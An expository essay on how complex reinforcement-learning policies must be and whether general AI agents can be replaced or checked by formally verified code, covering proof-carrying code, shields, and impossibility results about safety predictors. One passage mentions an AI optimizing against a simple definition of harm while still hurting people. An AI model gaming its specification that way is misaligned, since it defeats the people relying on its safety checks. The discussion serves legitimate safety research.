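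Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broader family called the majority tasks, in which the controller visits bits in turn and may flip each one. Feng and Zhong, in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), object that this gap disappears for neural networks, because a small network with a fixed number of layers can represent the rules, the policy and the values of these tasks. They construct two families of tasks with larger gaps.

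In the first family, the state contains a 3-SAT formula. The controller can give up for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one by one and earn 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula. The best first action depends on whether the formula is satisfiable, so computing the optimal policy is NP-complete. In the second family, the state contains a Boolean circuit, and each action evaluates one gate. The policy only has to evaluate gates whose inputs are ready, but the value depends on the circuit's final output.

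| Task | Rules | Optimal policy | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip two bits | Simple | Simple | Too hard for small constant-depth circuits |
| Evaluate a circuit | Simple | Simple | P-complete |
| Satisfy a formula or give up | Simple | NP-complete | NP-complete |

"Simple" means that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size are enough. P-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists doubt that parallel machines can speed them up much, but an ordinary program can still solve them quickly. Only the last row suggests an intrinsic limit on policies, and even there a controller that always gives up earns at least half the optimum.

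### Random tasks and real robots

Dong and colleagues tested whether complicated policies also arise by chance. They generated random tasks with one-dimensional states, two actions, a horizon of ten steps and rules with at most four straight pieces. They then calculated each optimal policy exactly. Of 1,000 tasks from their first generator, 8.6% had policies with more than 100 pieces. For a second generator, designed to make the rules fluctuate more, 68.7% of tasks had policies with more than 1,000 pieces.

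Complicated optimal policies are therefore not limited to one construction. But these counts are for exactly optimal policies, and a policy with far fewer pieces might achieve nearly the same return. In one of the random tasks, the optimal policy had 765 pieces and the Q-function about 40,000. DQN failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden neurons in a single layer. Such a network can have up to 16,385 pieces, which is more than enough for the policy but too few for the Q-function. The failure is therefore better evidence about learning Q-functions than about the size of good policies.

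On more realistic tasks, the evidence points the other way. Dong and colleagues tested simulated robots, including a hand that turns a cube and a humanoid with changing goals, and found none whose optimal Q-function a large network could not represent. With enough training, ordinary networks matched the best known performance on all of them. This shows that large networks are sufficient, but not whether a small tree or program would be.

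Zhu and colleagues fitted small networks to data from five simulated robots and found that the Q-function was consistently harder to approximate than the rules or the reward. Feng and Zhong ran a similar experiment on four simulated systems, also measuring the policy, and reported results that agree with that ordering. But nobody knows the optimal policy for a robot like HalfCheetah, so a trained network has to stand in for it, and part of the measured difficulty may come from that network's needless complexity.

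Robots also probably don't face anything like the binary-digit task, for physical reasons. In that task, an action changes the state by only 2^−H, its effect appears H steps later, and the controller has to choose it correctly in advance. But a walking robot can correct a poor step with the next one. The digit task also assumes perfect sensors. With a discount factor of 0.99, its optimal policy depends on the 101st binary digit, so the controller would have to measure the state to about 30 decimal places. Sensor noise would make such fine distinctions useless.

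Tasks that contain a combinatorial puzzle are closer to the cases the theorems cover. A delivery robot that needs the shortest tour of many addresses faces the traveling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. But if a somewhat longer tour is acceptable, a short, fast program can always find one at most 50% longer than the shortest. Tasks in which every approximation is hard, like those of Allender and colleagues, seem rarer outside games and adversarial settings.

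### Planning at run time

A controller can also work out its action when it needs it, instead of storing a rule for every state. Dong and colleagues prove that planning k steps ahead in the digit task reduces the number of pieces that the controller has to store. It needs the three-piece rules of the task and a Q-function with 2^(H−k+1) pieces, which it uses to judge the states at the end of each plan. For H = 10, the trade-off looks like this:

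| Steps planned ahead | Pieces in the stored Q-function | Action sequences to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 |
| 6 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 |

The two numbers in each row multiply to 2,048, so a simple planner saves storage only by taking more time. On the random task with 765 pieces, adding three planning steps to DQN was enough for a near-optimal return. Planning four steps ahead at test time also raised the returns of trained controllers on the simulated Humanoid. Planning helped little on simpler robots, where Dong and colleagues suspect the Q-functions are less complex.

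This bound does not apply to planning, because it concerns only stored functions with few pieces, and a planner computes a function with many pieces from a short description. The theorem of Allender and colleagues covers every polynomial-time computation, including planning within that limit, so a short planner would need more than polynomial time to choose its actions on the hardest tasks in that family.

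### Perception

Perception is an everyday example of a task that may have no short policy. A controller that opens a gate for cats but not for foxes has to contain some description of how cats and foxes look, and despite many attempts, nobody has written a short one that works on ordinary photographs. No theorem shows that a short description is impossible.

A counting argument gives a lower bound on program length when the controller must store many unrelated facts. Suppose a sorting machine sends each of 10,000 products to one of 16 chutes, assigned at random. For nearly any such assignment, a program needs about 40,000 bits, 4 for each product. Even a program that may misroute a tenth of the products needs about 31,000. Unlike in the digit task or Liberatore's bet, the program stays long under a moderate tolerance for error, and the bound rests on no unproven assumption. But the length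 comes from the table of chute assignments, which the task's description must also include.

It is unclear how much of ordinary vision resembles this table. Recognizing handwritten digits takes little storage, since the 290 numbers that Li and colleagues needed for a convolutional network fill about 1.2 kB, not counting the code. Recognizing thousands of kinds of objects probably takes far more, because many facts about their appearance don't follow from one another. The sizes of the networks that do it are only upper bounds on the storage required.

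A complicated image does not always require a complicated policy, however. Dong and colleagues point out that parts of the state can be arbitrarily hard to describe without affecting the reward, in which case the value function may stay simple. A lane-keeping controller can ignore the trees beside the road, and Weng's Breakout program needed only a short color-based detector. Perception makes a policy long only where the right action depends on distinctions that need a long description.

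## What follows for verifying general-purpose agents

The short controllers that researchers have found for pendulums, simulated robots and Atari games encourage a larger hope about AI safety. A general-purpose agent, such as a language model that runs code and uses tools, handles many kinds of tasks, but its network is far too large and messy for current verifiers. Perhaps engineers could replace it with code they can verify. The hopeful argument has four steps:

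1. Many tasks have short, near-optimal policies.
2. Engineers can verify short policies.
3. A capable agent amounts to a collection of such policies.
4. Engineers could therefore replace the agent with verified code.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the strongest case for this in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that neural networks are powerful because they are easy to train, rather than because they run efficiently. Small changes to the weights change the output smoothly, so training can improve a network step by step, whereas a search over programs has to jump between them. Once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code should be able to run it just as efficiently. A language model could write that code directly, or a second AI could study the trained network's internals and translate them into code. They concede that an AI may need human-level intelligence to turn everything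 it knows into code, and some researchers think a safety method that arrives at that point would be too late.

### Code policies for text games and robot planning

Classic control tasks and Atari games are a narrow sample, so it matters whether short policies exist elsewhere. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model, write complete policies for 16 one-player text games, including blackjack and the sliding-tile game 2048. The model revised its programs for up to 256 rounds, using feedback on illegal moves and rewards. The finished programs chose every move without calling a language model.

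The programs' average reward was 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 choosing each move itself at its high thinking setting. The lead is small. The programs did better on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight, and GPT-5.2 played each game only five times because of the cost. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640.

Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this test because they are much harder to solve with code. A good player has to anticipate the opponent, which often means simulating many continuations before each move. The program would need a model of the game as well as a strategy.

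In September, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on a harder kind of problem in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*. In task and motion planning, a robot must choose which objects to move and in what order, and find movements that avoid collisions. These choices depend on each other because moving one object can block the path to another. Each agent could experiment with a simulator but not read its source code, and had $20 of model usage to write one program per environment. The researchers then ran each program unchanged on 100 new instances.

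Hand-engineered planners existed for 16 of the 28 environments and solved 47% of instances there. The agents' programs solved 56% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 82% with Claude Opus 5 and 95% with GPT-6 Astra. The Opus and Astra programs took 2.1 and 0.5 seconds of computation per instance, compared with 29 seconds for the planners. This is strong evidence that one reusable program can cover many variations of a task. The programs received the exact position of every object, so the study does not cover perception.

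A few tests would miss some of the failures. In one environment, where the robot sorts cubes into bins, the Astra programs assigned cubes by the order in which the state listed them. That rule works with four cubes but failed on every instance with twenty. A proof could have exposed the error only if someone had first stated the correct goal, which the agent had guessed wrongly.

### Short policies that resist verification

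Verification does work on some small policies. In continuous MountainCar, König and colleagues proved that a tree brings the car to the goal within 200 steps from every standard start position. Their verifier splits the start positions into 16,384 intervals and follows each one. Further training then takes half of its starting points from the unproven intervals, and the cycle repeats up to five times. This method produced a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 when training ignored the unproven intervals.

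On cart-pole, which has four state variables to MountainCar's two, the same method extended the safety proofs from an average of 64 steps to at least 93, but never to the full 200. The policies also became worse at keeping the pole balanced, and their average return fell from 496 to 423.

A small controller is not necessarily easy to verify. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues show in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that verifying tree controllers is undecidable even for systems with the simplest dynamics, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. With a fixed number of steps, the problem becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) note that if the controlled system is complex enough, it is undecidable whether the system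 can reach a bad state even without a controller, so making the controller smaller cannot remove that difficulty.

These are worst cases, and a well-chosen proof can avoid the step-by-step growth. A verifier can look for an invariant, a region that contains every start state and no failure state, and that no single step can leave. Checking one step is then enough to prove that the system always stays safe. Bastani and colleagues did this for a toy version of Pong and suggested it for cart-pole, where their ten-step proof relied on several approximations. Finding such a region is usually the hard part.

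Programs with loops need invariants too. A proof about the parking program, which drives forward and back until there is room to leave, has to cover any number of repetitions. If each pass moves the car at least 5 cm toward the lane and the car needs to move 1 m, the loop ends after at most 20 passes. Someone has to derive that guarantee from the car's steering and the size of the gap, because it isn't in the program's text.

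A program of a few lines can also behave in ways that nobody can work out. Suppose a controller opens a valve whenever a cryptographic hash (a scrambled, fixed-length summary) of its input equals a certain number. To prove that the valve never opens, a verifier must show that no input has that hash, and cryptographers design hash functions so that there is no known shortcut for this.

Calls to a planner or simulator hide even more of a program's behavior. When Merler and colleagues gave their agents the environments' source code, many of the programs ran that code while choosing actions. In environments the agents had solved perfectly, the average time Astra's programs took per action rose from 1.3 to 50.4 milliseconds. To verify such a program in advance, engineers would have to reason about every plan the search might return. They could instead check each plan just before the robot carries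 it out, but the robot then needs a safe action for when no plan passes.

Verifying readable code leaves a different gap when the code depends on learned parts. In *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes readable code that makes a humanoid robot push buttons and lift boxes. The code outputs ten numbers, such as walking speed and hand positions, and a separate, frozen policy converts them into joint movements. In one version, that policy was trained with reinforcement learning. The code also needs the positions of objects, which on a real robot may come from a vision system.

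Verifying the readable code would leave the joint control and the vision unproved. Engineers could prove a conditional claim, for example that the hand reaches the button if position estimates are accurate to 2 cm and the body follows commands closely enough. They would then have to test whether those conditions hold. Results in simulation and on the physical robot can differ greatly. One of the programs written in simulation succeeded in only 20% of trials on the physical robot at first, and three rounds of revision there raised this to 90%.

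### How long a general agent has to be

Even if every task had a short, verifiable policy, an agent that handles all of them might have to be long. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a result of this kind for prediction. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence of bits and guesses the next bit. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg showed that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must be at least n bits long, give or take a constant.

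The proof takes a predictor and builds a sequence by always choosing the opposite of the predictor's next guess. If the predictor first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The predictor never learns the sequence because it is wrong every time. A program can produce the sequence by running the predictor and flipping its output, which takes only a few extra lines. Every predictor therefore fails on a sequence barely more complex than itself. Legg also describes a predictor of roughly n bits that learns every sequence up to complexity n, so the bound is nearly exact. The theorem extends to agents that learn from reward, because they have to predict which actions will earn it.

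The result is weaker evidence about practical agents than it seems, because it allows the predictor unlimited time. The sequences that require a long predictor take extremely long to compute. Legg shows that a single short predictor is enough for all sequences whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and follows the first one that fits the data so far. No real computer could do this for large n.

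A program that flips a fast predictor's guesses is also fast, so if the predictor has to be fast, the flipping argument applies to ordinary sequences again. A predictor for all such sequences must therefore be long or slow, much like controllers that either store a policy or plan at run time.

Legg also proves that, beyond a complexity of roughly 1,000 bits, no proof in a given consistent system of mathematics can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that complexity. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one and print the predictor it describes, which would give that predictor a much shorter description than the theorem allows. This rules out proving that an agent is fully general, but it doesn't rule out proving narrower properties, such as that the agent never exceeds a speed limit.

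Real tasks also cover only a small part of all possible sequences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent must handle 10,000 unrelated tasks and the shortest good program for each takes 1 kilobyte. If the programs share no code, they need about 10 megabytes, or 250,000 lines of 40 characters. If 900 of every 1,000 bytes are the same library code, the agent can store that code once, and the total falls to about 1 megabyte. Both totals are tiny next to the gigabytes of a large language model, so length alone does not rule out a verified replacement.

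Engineers could verify the 10,000 programs one by one, but programs that are safe separately can be unsafe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) makes this point about groups of agents. Suppose two heating programs may each draw up to 1,500 watts from a circuit that can carry 2,000. Either can run safely alone, but running both at full power would overload the circuit. Each program's safety proof would therefore have to include an assumption about what the other program does. The agent also needs a component that recognizes which task it faces, often from a picture or a vague request, and no list of programs covers tasks that nobody foresaw.

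### Checking what the agent writes

Instead of replacing the agent, engineers could leave it unverified and verify each controller it writes:

1. People state what the controller must never do, and what they assume about the system it controls.
2. The agent writes a controller and a proof that it meets this statement.
3. A small, trusted program checks the proof.
4. The hardware runs the controller only if the proof is valid.

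Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. In their plan, AI may write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. A checker that covers most of mathematics takes only 300 lines of Python. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, likewise note that a guarantee about an AI's output does not require anyone to understand the AI. With such a guarantee, the size of the agent's network doesn't matter, and the controller does not have to imitate a teacher.

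In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro identified writing the code and finding the proofs as the two hard steps. AI systems have since made great progress on proofs, including the machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. But a safe controller may still lack a usable proof. Tegmark and Omohundro correctly argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, but a proof that exists may be too long to write down. If every safe system had a short proof, PSPACE-complete verification problems would belong to NP, which most theorists doubt.

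Franco and Gershenson raise a different objection to the plan. They consider agents that can run any program, and prove that no algorithm can always predict whether such an agent will run a dangerous one. Their central example is an agent that runs some harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program requires predicting whether the harmless one finishes, which no algorithm can do in general.

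They also use a version of Legg's flipping trick. For any safety predictor, they construct an agent that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, so the predictor is always wrong about that agent. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, prediction becomes possible but PSPACE-complete.

These results rule out a checker that classifies every program correctly, but not one that rejects every program without a valid proof. Such a checker rejects some safe programs but never accepts one that violates the stated requirements. The plan therefore remains viable, but it is less useful the more often the agent fails to prove its safe programs safe.

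A checker can be much easier to write than a good policy, as game rules show. Illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. Lou and colleagues had the model write code that checks whether a move is legal, then had it propose moves until one passed. In test runs on all 145 games tested, including chess, the checkers admitted only legal moves. In 16 two-player games, the model with its checker won 56% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. This is only a partial analogy for safety, because the researchers tested the checkers by sampling and a legal move can still lose the game.

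An output check also covers only the outputs that pass through it. An agent that sends emails or persuades people can cause harm without submitting a controller, and each of those actions would need its own specification.

### Where supporters and skeptics disagree

Dalrymple and colleagues divide the problem into three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that connects them. They grade each part. Verifiers range from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Only levels 8 and above give strong guarantees. World models range from none, through black-box simulators and models that experts have audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. The highest level on the world model scale needs no model because the verified property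 holds in every possible world.

The following table applies this division to five claims of increasing ambition.

| Claim to prove | Specification | What the world model must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody logs in without valid credentials | Easy to state | The computer |
| A DNA synthesizer never makes a sequence on a fixed list | Easy to state | The machine and its sensors |
| A cart keeps its pole up for 200 steps | Easy to state | The cart's physics |
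| A new molecule never harms anyone | Hard to state | Human biology |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Hard to state | People and their circumstances |

The table leaves out the AI's size because it matters little once the check applies to outputs. Supporters and skeptics largely agree about the first two rows. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with computer security, where the requirement is simple, and Dalrymple and colleagues list DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens among the easier targets.

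The dispute begins when Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to biochemical design systems that produce only molecules that are provably safe for humans. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares such a demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A better theorem prover would not supply the missing knowledge of the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound falls quickly as n grows. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it is 82% over 200 steps and 37% over 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps needs an error rate of about one in 100,000, and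 someone has to justify that number with evidence from outside the proof.

Their second answer is that an AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so such models are possible. However, an attacker's model only has to be right about one plan that works, while a verifier's model has to cover every way harm could occur. The attacker's model may also be a network that nobody can read. The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write models down, but it does not make them accurate.

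Specifications are hard to get right even where the physics is clear. An AI that optimizes hard against a simple definition of "harm" may find actions that satisfy the definition and still hurt people. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications for capable systems may need to be very accurate. They expect AI to help by proposing and criticizing specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep control of this step, with AI assistance.

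A proof also applies to a design, and the physical machine may differ from that design because of a manufacturing fault or tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys, and they list provable tamper detection and trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but thinks it can't substitute for other safety work and would be uncompetitive as a replacement for general AI. This view conflicts with Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to deploy only AGI (artificial general intelligence) that consists of proof-carrying code. The robot planning study weakens the objection about competitiveness for well-defined tasks, since its frozen programs beat the specialized planners. But an agent wrote those programs, and an agent would still be needed to write new ones.

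Later impossibility results depend heavily on their definitions. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if it is assumed to be safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. The result is a warning against demanding perfection in every domain, but it does not affect a proof that a robot arm stays out of a marked area.

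### What each explanation of failed distillation would imply

The four explanations of why distillation fails lead to different conclusions about this program of research.

If trees or simple programs cannot express a good policy briefly, engineers should use a richer language and build verifiers for it, such as one that can handle the braking cart's curved boundary. Failure to distill a policy into a tree would then be weak evidence against agents that write ordinary code, though their code may be harder to verify than a tree.

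If the teacher's solution is needlessly complicated, copying it is the wrong approach. That would count against the proposal to translate a trained network's internals into code, because a faithful translation would keep the unnecessary complexity. It would favor agents that write a controller directly from the task, with a checker whose verdict doesn't depend on how the agent found the controller.

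If the learning procedure misses good small policies, better search should help, and progress in AI would improve the prospects for verification. In robot planning, the three agents had the same task descriptions and language, yet their success rates on the 16 environments with planners ranged from 56% to 95%. Verification would still need a specification and a world model, which better program search does not provide.

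If every good policy for a task is long, changing the language, teacher or search will not produce a good small controller. Engineers could then try to verify a large controller, accept a lower return from a small one, or leave the large one unverified and add a shield, a component that overrides unsafe actions while the system runs. König and colleagues note that the shield itself must be provably safe and must stay in place after deployment.

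Even if every good policy for a task is long, the task may still have a short shield, because staying safe can be much simpler than performing well. But a shield that forced every car to its minimum speed, like the three-node cruise control, would be of little use. A useful shield has to leave the controller enough freedom to perform well, which may make the shield long too.
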